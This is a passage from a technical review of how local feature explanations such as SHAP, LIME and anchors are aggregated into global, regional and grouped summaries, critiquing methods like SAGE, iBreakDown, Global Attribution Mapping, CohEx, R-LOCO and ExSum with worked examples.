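An average also hides how unevenly a feature's influence is spread. Suppose 2% of loan applicants have a certain mark on their record, and the mark adds 0.5 to a risk score. The SHAP value is 0.49 for those applicants and −0.01 for everyone else, so the mean absolute value is 0.0196. A feature that half the applicants have, and that adds only 0.04 to the score, has almost the same mean absolute value. Yet the mark may decide the outcome for a small group, while the other feature hardly matters to anyone. The mean square is about twelve times as large for the mark, so it distinguishes the two features, but it doesn't show which applicants are in the group. Plots of every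 local value keep this information.

### Averaging contributions to accuracy

Mean absolute SHAP values measure how much a feature moves the output, whether or not the movement makes the prediction better. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a score called SAGE that measures how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy. For a set of features S, let f_S(x) be the average output of the model given only the values of those features. With true label Y and a loss function ℓ such as squared error, the value of the set is the reduction in loss compared with always giving the average prediction:

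v(S) = E( ℓ(E(f(X)), Y) ) − E( ℓ(f_S(X), Y) )

SAGE divides v for the full set among the features by the Shapley rule. Because this rule is linear, each feature's share equals the signed mean of its SHAP values for the model's reduction in loss on each case. SAGE is therefore also an average of local explanations, though they explain loss rather than predictions. Computing it directly takes much less computation than explaining each case first. In Covert and colleagues' experiments, it took between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth as many runs of the model.

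The two scores differ when a model relies on a useless feature. Suppose the model outputs x₁, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while an unrelated coin toss sets the true label to +1 or −1. The mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ is 1, because x₁ completely determines the output. With squared error, its SAGE value is −1, because the model's loss is 2, while always predicting 0 would give a loss of 1. Covert and colleagues used this property of SAGE to find faulty data. When they shifted the month by one in a bank marketing dataset, the month's SAGE value fell well below its value on correct data.

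The paper that introduced SAGE tested it as a ranking by retraining models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets, then checking how well the total score of the included features correlated with the model's loss. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets and was close to the best on the other two. Its correlations ranged from 0.99 for bank marketing to 0.49 for images of handwritten digits. Its lead over the much simpler permutation test, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures the loss of accuracy, was never more than 0.003. The comparison did not include mean absolute SHAP values.

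SAGE cannot reliably distinguish an interaction from two separate effects either. If models A and B both predict their labels perfectly, each feature gets a SAGE value of 0.5 in A and 0.25 in B under squared error. The values differ only because B's outputs vary less. Rescaling B to (x₁ + x₂)/√2 raises its features' values to 0.5 as well. The values of v do distinguish the models before averaging: x₁ alone removes none of the loss in A and half of it in the rescaled B. The Shapley rule eliminates this difference by averaging over the orders in which the features can be added.

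### Additive explanations of models with interactions

Averaging over the orders in which features are fixed can hide an interaction even in the explanation of a single prediction. Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic and explained its prediction that a two-year-old boy in second class had a 96% chance of survival. They used LIME, SHAP and Break Down, a method that fixes the features one at a time in a single order and records how the average prediction changes at each step. SHAP averages the Break Down results over all possible orders.

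| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Break Down (sex, class, age) | Break Down (sex, age, class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.16 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sex | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Ticket class | −0.03 | 0.24 | −0.07 | 0.48 |

LIME and SHAP disagree about the sign of all three features. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute this to interactions, but LIME also samples its inputs differently, so the two Break Down results are clearer evidence of an interaction. Travelling in second class lowers the predicted chance of survival by 7 percentage points if the passenger's age has not yet been fixed, since most passengers in that class were adults. Once the age is fixed at that of a small child, second class raises the chance by 48 points. The SHAP value of 0.24 averages results like these and matches neither. An average of SHAP values over all passengers is even further from the effect of second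 class on the predictions for children.

Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, gives two features a joint contribution when their combined effect differs enough from the sum of their separate effects. In this case, it gives age and class a joint contribution of 53.5 points. They applied it to 50 predictions from each of four models on each of 28 datasets, for 5,600 explanations in all. They report that about 71% contained an interaction, but the counts in their tables add up to only 2,036, or 36%. Those counts give 51% for random forests, 33% for boosted trees of depth two, and 46% for boosted trees of depth three.

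The fourth kind of model, boosted trees of depth one, cannot contain interactions, yet the method detected them in 15% of cases. Gosiewska and Biecek say correlations between features caused these false positives. How often the method found interactions also varied greatly between datasets. On one, it found none in any model, and on another it found them in every explanation of the three models that could have them. So an analyst cannot assume that a given model has interactions or that it has none.

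Other comparisons also find that additive methods do worst where features interact. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) describes a genetics case in which several importance measures, including SHAP, identified the genes with the largest independent effects but gave conflicting results for genes involved in interactions. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested LIME, SHAP and other methods against correct answers derived from the formulas of thousands of synthetic models. All the methods eventually misattributed importance, especially when features interacted.

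*A comparative study of additive local explanation methods based on feature influences*, which covers 304 datasets, is more favourable to global use. It concludes that LIME and SHAP produce intelligible global explanations but are imprecise about individual predictions. An intelligible ranking can still mislead. The scores for model A are as easy to read as those for model B, but they suggest two separate effects that model A does not have.

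### A score of zero for a feature the model uses

Analysts sometimes drop features that score low in a ranking, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that even a mean absolute SHAP value of exactly zero does not guarantee that a feature is safe to discard. They define a feature as safe to discard if the model gives the same output for any two possible inputs that differ only in that feature.

One counterexample has two features and data that lie on a ring in the plane. The output varies with both features, yet the SHAP value of the first is zero at every point on the ring. The model assigns one output to each cell of a grid over the plane. SHAP values are linear in these outputs, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find outputs that make the first feature's SHAP value zero across the ring. Among these solutions, it selects one with a large difference between the outputs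 of two cells on the ring that differ only in the first feature.

The same thing can happen with just three kinds of applicant. In the table below, nobody over 65 is still working and nobody under 65 has retired, so the combinations in the last three rows never occur. The model is a formula, so it still gives an output for them.

| Employment | Age group | Share of applicants | Output | SHAP, employment | SHAP, age |
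|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| employed | under 65 | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| self-employed | under 65 | 25% | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| retired | 65 or over | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| employed | 65 or over | none | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| self-employed | 65 or over | none | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| retired | under 65 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among applicants under 65, the output depends entirely on employment, yet SHAP gives employment an attribution of 0 in the first row. If employment is added first, SHAP fixes it at "employed" and draws the age group from the data. Half the draws give an output of 1 and half give −3, so the average output falls from 0 to −1. If employment is added second, the age group is already fixed at "under 65", for which the average output is 0, and employment raises it to 1. The two contributions, −1 and 1, average to 0.

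The −3 is for an employed person over 65, and the data contains no such person. The usual version of SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, so it runs the model on impossible combinations, whose outputs can offset the real effect. As a result, SHAP attributes the whole difference between employed and self-employed applicants to their age group, which is the same for both. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0 for employment and 0.5 for age, so an analyst who relied on them would drop the wrong feature.

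Bhattacharjee and colleagues built their example deliberately and do not estimate how often training produces such a model by accident. But deliberate construction is a realistic concern. They note that in 2020 Slack and colleagues made an unfair model look fair by exploiting SHAP's use of points outside the data.

The solution is to include the impossible combinations as well. The *extended support* contains every combination of the values that each feature takes separately, so it includes all six rows in the example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a model's output does not depend on a feature anywhere on the extended support if and only if the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. They write the SHAP value as the difference between two averages of the model's output, one over sets that include the feature and one over sets that do not. If the difference is zero everywhere,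 the averages are equal, and since the second does not depend on the feature, neither does the first. The hard part is to show that one can recover the model from the first average without reintroducing a dependence on the feature.

The repair, which takes only a few lines of code, is to shuffle each column of the data independently, compute SHAP values on the shuffled data, and average their absolute values as before. Shuffling keeps each feature's own distribution but removes the dependence between features. In the example, the repair raises employment's score from 0 to 0.5. A version of the guarantee also holds for KernelSHAP, the most widely used approximation, even if its results are far from the true SHAP values.

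Scores are rarely exactly zero in practice, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a result for small ones. Suppose the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's score on shuffled data is at most ε. Then some function that does not use the feature reproduces the model's output with a mean squared error below d²ε. This bound is loose. A function that always outputs 0.5 has a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so with ten features the theorem is informative only for scores below 0.0025. The error is also averaged over the shuffled data, so it could be much larger on real cases if they make up only a small part of those data.

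The repair can also lead an analyst to keep a feature unnecessarily, if the model uses it only for combinations that never occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say better methods exist for selecting features, and recommend theirs to people who already use SHAP to do so. An analyst still cannot tell from a high score how the model uses a feature. After the repair, employment and age both score 0.5 in the example, as do both features of model A and both features of model B.

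### Reporting uncertainty and direction

Several recent proposals add statistics to the ranking. One such statistic is a margin of error, which requires defining the quantity being estimated. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) treats the trained model as fixed. The SHAP values of independent test cases are then a random sample, so ordinary statistical tests apply to them. A feature that passes such a test matters to this particular model, but the test does not account for the possibility that training on other data might have produced a different model.

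Whitehouse and colleagues instead estimate the scores one would get by explaining the true average outcome for each input, which no one knows exactly. If one trains a model and averages the sizes of its SHAP values, the model's errors carry over into the average. Taking absolute values makes this worse, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel, and a feature with no real effect will usually get a positive score. Standard confidence intervals would be valid only if the model's error shrank faster with more data than is generally possible.

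Their solution adds two correction terms that cancel the main effect of these errors. The absolute value is also difficult to handle because it has a sharp corner at zero, and many features have no effect on part of the population. They therefore replace |φ| with the smooth function |φ| · tanh(β|φ|), which approaches |φ| as β grows, and they increase β with the sample size. This gives the first confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values. The method assumes that any combination of feature values from different cases is possible, which rules out data like the ring.

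The *φ-Table*, by Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), adds the direction of each effect. It selects the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values and uses them to fit a linear regression to the model's outputs, with all variables on a common scale. For each feature, it lists the SHAP score and the regression coefficient with a confidence interval. It also gives the regression's fidelity (the share of the variation in the model's output that it reproduces) and how much the coefficients change across resamples of the data.

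A feature can be important without having a clear direction of effect. If a feature is distributed symmetrically around zero and the output rises with its square, the feature can have a large SHAP score but a regression coefficient of zero, because the output rises on both sides of zero. In a synthetic test with known effects, Kim and colleagues found that 56% of the features SHAP ranked highest had no clear direction. For random forests trained on seven real datasets, the share of top features whose interval included zero ranged from 0% to 36%.

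One of these forests predicts house prices in California. Median income ranks first and has a clearly positive coefficient of 0.78. The average number of people per household ranks second, but its coefficient is −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07. Because that interval includes zero, the table doesn't show whether crowded homes raise or lower the predicted price, though someone who saw only the ranking might well assume one or the other.

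The intervals are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the top features in advance. They also apply only to the best linear summary of the model, which may describe the model poorly. In a test where Kim and colleagues could compute the correct coefficients, the intervals contained them at least 97% of the time on six datasets but only 75% on the California data.

The φ-Table does distinguish models A and B. For model B, both coefficients are about 0.71 and the fidelity is 1, so the regression describes the model completely. For model A, both coefficients and the fidelity are zero, which shows that a linear summary does not work. The table does not show what would work instead, since a model that outputs −x₁·x₂ has the same table as model A but makes the opposite prediction for every input.

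## Selecting, grouping and joining local explanations

The φ-Table gives the same result for x₁·x₂ and −x₁·x₂ because it describes each feature with a single row for all inputs. Other methods keep more of the information in the local explanations by showing a few of them in full, plotting all of them, or sorting the inputs into groups and explaining each group separately. A *regional explanation* is one that holds for a stated group of inputs, rather than for one input or all of them.

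### Choosing which explanations to read

Together with LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed *submodular pick*, an algorithm that chooses a small set of explained cases for a person to read. It takes n explained cases and a budget B, the number of explanations the person is willing to look at. It arranges the explanations in a table W with one row per case and one column per feature, where W_ij is the absolute LIME weight of feature j in case i. The importance I_j of a feature is the square root of its column total, the same score that Ribeiro and colleagues use to rank words. The *coverage* of a set V of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

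c(V) = Σ_j I_j · 1[ W_ij > 0 for some i in V ]

The bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A second explanation with the same features as the first adds no coverage, so the algorithm avoids near-duplicates.

Finding the set of B cases with the highest coverage is NP-hard, so the algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning that a case never adds more to a set than it would add to a smaller set contained in it. This guarantees that the algorithm reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible coverage.

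This guarantee concerns which features the reader sees, and seeing them may not be enough to work out how the model uses them. For example, if W holds the SHAP values of model A, which outputs x₁·x₂, or model B, which outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2, every entry is 0.5. Any one case then covers both features, and the others add no coverage. If the algorithm picks (1, 1), the reader sees the only explanation that is the same for both models. Choosing cases by coverage can even lower the validity of the rules that a reader infers from them.

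The algorithm is better suited to detecting that a model relies on features it should ignore, which Ribeiro and colleagues tested in a simulation. They added ten artificial features that were related to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other and test accuracies at least 5% apart. The simulated user distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in the B explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick found the better forest more often than any alternative. Its lead over randomly chosen LIME explanations was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

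They also tested the algorithm by having crowd workers, 100 per condition, compare two newsgroup classifiers. One was the classifier from the earlier example, whose accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out posts to 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about religion. The other, trained with many misleading words removed, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Each worker saw six explained posts, with six words in each explanation, and judged which classifier would do better in the real world. Workers did well in every condition, and they chose considerably better when submodular pick selected the posts than when the posts were random.

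In a further experiment, workers who knew nothing about machine learning marked words for deletion over three rounds, and the retrained classifiers became more accurate on the religion pages. Submodular pick again did better than random selection, and workers deleted an average of 200 words with it instead of 157. These experiments measured how people used the explanations, which were clearly useful. But a worker can realise that "Posting" should not matter after seeing it in only one explanation, without being able to predict what the classifier will do with a new post.

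### Showing every attribution at once

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) make the strongest case that local explanations do add up to an understanding of the whole model. They call them "building blocks for global understanding" and combine thousands of them in plots that keep each case visible. This requires fast explanations. Their algorithm, TreeExplainer, computes exact SHAP values for tree-based models in time that grows with the square of the trees' depth rather than exponentially with the number of features. For their kidney disease dataset, they estimate that sampling would have taken almost two days of computing to produce reliable SHAP values and over three years to do the same for the interactions.

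Their main example is a model of 6,765 small trees that predicts the risk of death for 14,407 people from 79 features. A *summary plot* has a row for each feature and a dot for each person. The dot's position shows the feature's SHAP value for that person, and its colour shows the feature's value. Many of the medical measurements have a long tail of dots on the right, meaning they matter little for most people but greatly raise the predicted risk for a few. The mean absolute SHAP value hides such a group, as it did in the example of the mark on 2% of applicants' records.

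A *dependence plot* shows one feature, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced both kinds of plot. Plotting the attribution of x₁ against x₁ separates the two models that every average confuses:

| Value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₁ in model A | SHAP value of x₁ in model B |
|---|---|---|
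| 1 | 0.5 if x₂ = 1, −0.5 if x₂ = −1 | 0.5 |
| −1 | −0.5 if x₂ = 1, 0.5 if x₂ = −1 | −0.5 |

The plot has two points on a rising line for model B and four points at the corners of a square for model A. With the version of SHAP used here, a feature's own effect depends only on its own value, so any vertical spread must come from interactions. Colouring the points by x₂ also distinguishes model A from −x₁·x₂, because the two colours swap places between the two plots.

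Lundberg and colleagues found this kind of spread in the mortality model. A systolic blood pressure of 180 raises the predicted risk much more for younger people than for older ones, and colouring the dots by age shows this. But colour can show only one other feature at a time, and the analyst has to choose the right one. In a model that outputs x₁·x₂·x₃, with each feature equal to 1 or −1, the SHAP value of x₁ is a third of the output. Colouring by x₂ alone shows no pattern, since x₃ can still give the output either sign.

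*SHAP interaction values* measure interactions directly. They replace the list of attributions for one prediction with a square table that has each feature's own effect on the diagonal and the interaction of each pair in the other cells. At (1, 1), the table for model A has 0 in both diagonal cells and 0.5 in the other two, while the table for model B has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. One such table is enough to work out all four outputs of either model. With 79 features, however, each person's table covers 3,081 pairs, and it still splits any interaction among three or more features across the pairs.

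In the mortality model, plotting the interaction between age and sex showed that the gap in predicted risk between men and women is largest at about age 60. The summary plot does not show this, because being male raises the predicted risk at every age.

Plotting all the attributions doesn't help when the attributions are misleading. In the earlier example with three kinds of applicant, the dependence plot for employment is flat, although employment determines the output for everyone under 65. The plot for age group contains a clue, since the attributions for people under 65 are split between 1 and −1, and colouring the points by employment would show why.

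Lundberg and colleagues mostly tested the local explanations. TreeExplainer did better than seven other methods across 21 measures of explanation quality, and it agreed with people's own explanations of simple models in 12 scenarios. They give worked examples of the global plots but do not measure what readers learn from the plots.

The most convincing example concerns a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Lundberg and colleagues explained the model's error on each case, rather than its output, and plotted the attributions over time. They had deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not noticeable in the overall error, but the attributions for one of the rooms changed abruptly when it happened. The plots also revealed two real problems that had been unknown, a temporary fault in the hospital's electronic records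 and a gradual change in how long one heart procedure took. As with submodular pick, the explanations helped people find a fault, but here those people were the researchers who had designed the plots.

### Grouping inputs by their explanations

A plot of every case leaves the reader to find the patterns. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) automates that search with a method called Global Attribution Mapping, which sorts a set of local attributions into a chosen number of groups, K. The method takes the absolute value of every attribution and divides it by the total for that case, so that each explanation becomes a list of percentages. It then measures the distance between every two explanations and picks K of them at random as the central examples, or medoids, of the groups. It assigns every other explanation to the nearest medoid, replaces each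 medoid with the member of its group that is closest to the rest, and repeats these two steps. The output is one typical explanation for each group, along with the group's size and members.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Ibrahim and colleagues treat explanations as weighted rankings. If p and q are two explanations, one of their two distances is

Σ p_i q_i · p_j q_j, over all pairs of features i and j that p and q rank in opposite orders

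As a result, two almost identical explanations can be further apart than two nearly opposite ones. The distance between (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) is about 0.062, but the distance between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) is only 0.008, because each feature has a small weight in one of the two explanations. The other distance, which uses the squared differences in rank, also puts the almost identical pair further apart.

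The method found the right groups in a test with known structure. Ibrahim and colleagues generated data in which only feature A predicted the label for half of the cases and only feature B for the other half, and trained a small network that was 99% accurate. From LIME explanations of 2,000 cases, the method formed a group of 953 with 93% of the weight on A and a group of 1,047 with 95% on B. When A was the predictive feature for 75% of the cases, the group for A contained 72%. But the grouping can be no more reliable than the explanations it is based on. With Integrated Gradients instead of LIME on the balanced data, the groups had 610 and 1,390 members, and the sizes varied greatly with the choice of reference input.

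On a dataset of mushrooms, the method produced three groups that ranked the top features in nearly the same way. A separate model, made of boosted trees, relied on mostly the same features, which Ibrahim and colleagues take as confirmation. This is weak evidence about the network because, as they acknowledge, two accurate models can use different features.

Their two user studies used data on applications for home credit. In the first, 55 crowd workers saw the importance scores as a bar chart and had to remove the three least important features. In 94% of cases they chose the random features that the researchers had added, which shows that people can read the chart. In the second, 55 credit-modelling practitioners compared the method with submodular pick, and their preferences were split about equally between the method, submodular pick and neither.

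Making all the attributions positive discards what distinguishes models A and B. Every explanation of either model becomes (50%, 50%), so all the inputs fall into one group. Keeping the signs would put (1, 1) and (−1, −1) together in model A, and the other two inputs in a second group. This grouping is correct, but each group contains opposite corners of the input space, so it is hard to describe by a range of values.

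Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CohEx*, address this problem by requiring each group, which they call a cohort, to occupy its own part of the input space. They also object to calculating local explanations once and averaging them within each cohort, because LIME and SHAP explanations depend partly on what the model does outside the cohort.

Their algorithm, also called CohEx, takes a model, a dataset, a local explanation method and an approximate number of cohorts. It works as follows:

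1. Choose some inputs at random as centres, and assign every other input to the nearest one.
2. Explain each input again, using only data from its own cohort.
3. Average the explanations in each cohort.
4. Add or remove centres to reduce the squared differences between the individual explanations and their cohort's average, with a penalty for having too many cohorts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there is no further improvement, then start again from new random centres and keep the best result.

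In Model A, the output is x₂ within the cohort where x₁ = 1 and −x₂ within the cohort where x₁ = −1. Recalculating the attributions within each cohort therefore removes the interaction from the explanations and makes it part of the definition of the cohorts. A reader who knows which cohort an input belongs to, and the sign of x₂'s effect there, can predict every output. However, the recalculated attribution of x₁ is zero in both cohorts, so a reader who looks only at the attributions would miss the feature that separates the cohorts.

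Meng and colleagues compared CohEx with other methods on three tasks. The table gives the results for a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, explained with SHAP. VINE groups cases by their explanations alone, and REPID divides the input space with a decision tree. Lower numbers are better in the first three columns. In the last, 100% means repeated runs always produced the same groups, and 0% means they agreed no more than random groups would.

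| Method | Spread of explanations within groups | Change in explanation when the model changes elsewhere | Change in explanation when a random case joins | Agreement of groups between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.66 | 3.60 | 3.08 | 80% |
| REPID | 1.16 | 2.53 | 2.11 | 100% |
| CohEx without recalculation | 0.48 | 3.19 | 2.60 | 39% |
| CohEx | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 44% |

Recalculation makes an explanation depend much less on what the model does outside the cohort. The advantage in the first column is harder to interpret, because recalculated SHAP values add up to the difference between a prediction and the cohort's own average. When the outputs in a cohort are similar, both the values and the differences between them shrink. CohEx also produces quite different groups each time it runs, with 41% agreement on a synthetic medical task and 33% on images of digits. All of these tests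 measure stability or how well an average fits the explanations it was computed from. Meng and colleagues did not test whether people could use the cohorts.

### Pooling by named parts of images and texts

The same feature can appear anywhere in an image, so averaging attributions pixel by pixel across images makes little sense. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, pool attributions by what the pixels show. For each image, a saliency map gives every pixel an attribution, and a second model divides the image into named segments such as "eyes" or "mane". The method averages the attributions within each segment, takes the absolute value as the segment's score and ranks the segments. It then averages the scores or ranks for each name over all the images.

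Hinns and Martens tested this on networks that distinguish horses from zebras. They put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra training images and varied the proportion of images that had one. They explained each network's predictions for test images that all had watermarks. When at least 15% of the zebra training images had a watermark, the watermark ranked clearly among the influential segments. The networks' accuracy with and without watermarks remained similar until the proportion exceeded 25%. At the highest proportions the difference grew to 50 percentage points, because the networks classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every other image as a horse.

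The test measured agreement with a known fault in the model, and the pooled explanations revealed the fault before accuracy did. This matters in practice because a well-known image collection had a similar watermark on about 20% of its horse images. But Hinns and Martens had asked the segmentation model for twelve segments, including "watermark". An analyst who did not already suspect a watermark might not have asked for it.

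A segment's average score also depends on which images are counted. A segment that appears in few images can have a high average over those images but a low average over all images, where its score counts as zero whenever it is absent. Hinns and Martens report both, since averaging over all images can hide rare features, and averaging only over the images that contain a segment does not show that it is rare.

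For text, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, aggregate anchors. Their method goes through every word of every text in a dataset and tests whether the word is an anchor by itself. To do this, it replaces other words with plausible alternatives from a language model. For each class, it then counts how often each word w is an anchor, A⁺(w), and how often it occurs without being one, A⁻(w). With the settings used in the experiments, the ranking follows the score

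2 · A⁺(w) / ΣA⁺ − A⁻(w) / ΣA⁻

where the sums run over all words. A word that accounts for 2% of all anchors and 1% of the other occurrences scores 0.03. A common word such as "the" might also account for 2% of the anchors by chance, but if it makes up 5% of the other occurrences, its score is −0.01. The subtraction thus removes words that are frequent but have little effect.

Mor and colleagues tested the rankings on four datasets of tweets and product reviews. They deleted each ranking's top 20 words from all the texts, one after another, and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted class. Their own score consistently produced the steepest initial fall, though the square-root score and the class-sensitive score performed about as well overall. The worst score was the share of a word's occurrences that are anchors. It is equivalent to the plain average, which did slightly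 better than the others on sentiment in the experiments of van der Linden and colleagues. The reversal is partly due to the anchors, because a word that occurs once and happens to be an anchor gets the highest possible share. The tests also differ, since Mor and colleagues deleted only the 20 highest-ranked words overall, and deleting a rare word leaves most texts unchanged.

A second test checks whether a word pushes the model towards a class wherever it occurs. Mor and colleagues wrote short sentences that contained a top word and added them to every text with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews reduced the classifier's accuracy by 60%, whereas the same sentence with "usual" instead of "small" reduced it by 8%. In all eight examples they report, the top word had a far greater effect than its substitute. Because they wrote the sentences by hand, the results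 show that the list can reveal serious weaknesses, but not how often its words have such an effect.

Applying the original anchor program to 10,000 texts took almost two days. Mor and colleagues reduced this to about an hour with better code and then made the computation up to 30 times faster, for instance by accepting less certain anchors. The faster versions generally shared about 80% of their top words with the full version. *A Sea of Words* (2022) points out that when a prediction is easy to anchor, the original program picks at random among several valid anchors, so aggregating its results would add another source of randomness.

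The output is a ranked list of single words, not a set of rules. Testing each word separately loses combinations such as the anchor on "not" and "bad". One list for the toy reviews has "not" at the top but does not show how it affects the words that follow. Mor and colleagues leave combinations of words to future work because there are so many candidates. Joining complete anchors into a set of rules would also require deciding how to handle texts that match two conflicting anchors or none.

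Attributions can be pooled over less than a whole dataset. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model!* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains a detector of chatbot-written messages and pools its attributions by what a message does, such as stating a preferred hotel area. About 70% of human evaluators preferred the resulting reports to ordinary attributions. However, the reports also put the explanation into plain language, so the preference may have little to do with pooling. The evaluators also did not have to predict what the detector would do.

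### Finding regions and explaining each one

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) argue that SHAP and LIME are the wrong starting point for finding groups. Their example is a model that outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. When x₆ is negative, the model ignores x₃, but the SHAP value of x₃ is usually not zero because SHAP also averages over positive values of x₆.

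Their method, R-LOCO, measures a feature's importance by how much worse a prediction becomes without it. It needs a dataset of inputs and outputs, a model trained on all the features, and, for each feature, another model trained without it. It calculates the loss from removing each feature for every case, groups cases with similar losses, and uses the average losses in each group to explain all its members. It assigns a new input to the group whose members have the smallest total distance from it. As written, this rule favours small groups. An input that is one unit away from each of 100 cases has a total distance of 100, so it would join a group of ten cases that are each five units away, where the total is 50.

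Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models that switch between formulas in this way. For each input, they counted how many features in the active formula were among the method's top features, excluding the features that control the switching. The table gives the percentage of active features that each method found over 50 runs. LOCO is the global version of R-LOCO, with one set of importances for all inputs.

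| Method | Linear formulas | Nonlinear formulas | Formulas with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the correct groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

These results measure agreement with the model and show that R-LOCO works well if it finds the right groups. However, the 41% figure for SHAP is hard to reconcile with SHAP's definition. When x₆ is negative, the exact SHAP values of x₁ and x₃ are 0.75·x₁ and 0.25·x₃. Ranking the features other than x₆ by these values would find about 80% of the active features. The scoring also suits a regional method, because it counts x₁ as important whenever the active formula contains it, even if x₁ is 0.01 and contributes almost nothing to the output.

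Amoukou and Brunel compared the methods on two real datasets, about diabetes and California house prices. They replaced the features that each method ranked highest with zeros and measured how much the predictions deteriorated. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the California data it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly ahead when more features were replaced. Averaging SHAP values within clusters was no better than using individual SHAP values on the diabetes data. Amoukou and Brunel conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to identify the regions. This result is evidence against the clustering that Lundberg and colleagues propose, though it comes from only one dataset.

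Like Global Attribution Mapping, R-LOCO groups cases by the size of an effect, which hides a reversal in its direction. Amoukou and Brunel give the example of a model that outputs x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when it is negative. If both features can only be 1 or −1, this is model A. Removing either feature increases the squared error by x₂² in both regions, so R-LOCO does not separate the two regions. Adding the signed change in the prediction to the description of each case separates them.

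### Describing the groups and placing new inputs in them

To predict the model's output for a new input, a person has to know which group the input belongs to. Global Attribution Mapping groups inputs by their explanations, which can't be calculated without running the model. Its groups can therefore organise cases the model has already decided, but they don't help a person predict the next one. CohEx and R-LOCO avoid this problem by assigning inputs according to their distance from known cases. But nobody can judge distance across dozens of features by eye, and that distance can change if income is recorded in thousands of dollars instead of dollars.

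A description in words is more useful. Amoukou and Brunel trained a decision tree to predict an input's group from its features. For the linear example, the tree split first on whether x₆ was positive, which is the model's rule. When they grouped the cases by feature values instead of by importance, the tree split first on features unrelated to the switch. REPID builds its groups with a tree from the start, so its descriptions are exact. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, it produced the same groups in every run on two of the three tasks, but explanations varied more within its groups than within CohEx's.

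The number of groups is also a choice, ranging from one group for all inputs, which amounts to a global explanation, to one group per input, which leaves only the local explanations. Ibrahim and colleagues choose the number with the silhouette score, which compares how similar explanations are within groups and between them. On a dataset of irises, the score was 0.95 for three groups, 0.78 for four and 0.65 for two, and the three groups matched the three species almost perfectly. Because these groups mostly reproduce the model's predictions, a reader learns little from them about when the model will predict each species.

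Using too many groups may do little harm to accuracy. R-LOCO found between 96% and 98% of the active features in the linear example whether it used 2, 4, 8 or 20 groups. But the model has only two formulas, so a reader of 20 explanations would have to notice that most of them are repeats. Using too few groups is worse because each group then mixes cases that the model treats differently. Amoukou and Brunel show that the resulting error grows in proportion to the share of cases that belong in other groups.

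Explanations also change abruptly at the border between groups. The abrupt change is correct if the model also switches there, as it does when x₆ crosses zero. If the model changes gradually, two almost identical applicants on either side of the border get different explanations, and neither explanation describes the transition. R-LOCO sets aside inputs that are equally close to two groups as "undecidable", but that covers only exact ties. When the border moves between runs, as it often does with CohEx, an applicant near it may get a different explanation even if the model and data stay the same.

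## Measuring how far a pattern seen in explanations holds

People who read a few selected explanations, a plot or a list of groups usually come away with a general claim, for example that a sentiment model gives a lot of weight to strongly positive words. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) proposes testing such claims on explanations that weren't used to form them, and compares this to measuring accuracy. People don't conclude from one correct prediction that a model classifies positive reviews well, because a model that guesses at random gets half of them right, but they often accept a claim about how a model works after reading a handful of explanations.

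### Turning a claim into a rule

ExSum, short for "explanation summary", treats every word in every text as a separate case with its own attribution. A rule has two parts: a condition that picks out certain words, and a range in which the attributions of those words should fall. Let U be a random word, drawn by picking a random text and then a random word in it, and let V be a second word drawn in the same way. Three numbers describe the rule:

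coverage = P( the rule applies to U )

validity = P( U's attribution is in the rule's range for U | the rule applies to U )

sharpness = 1 − P( V's attribution is in the rule's range for U | the rule applies to U )

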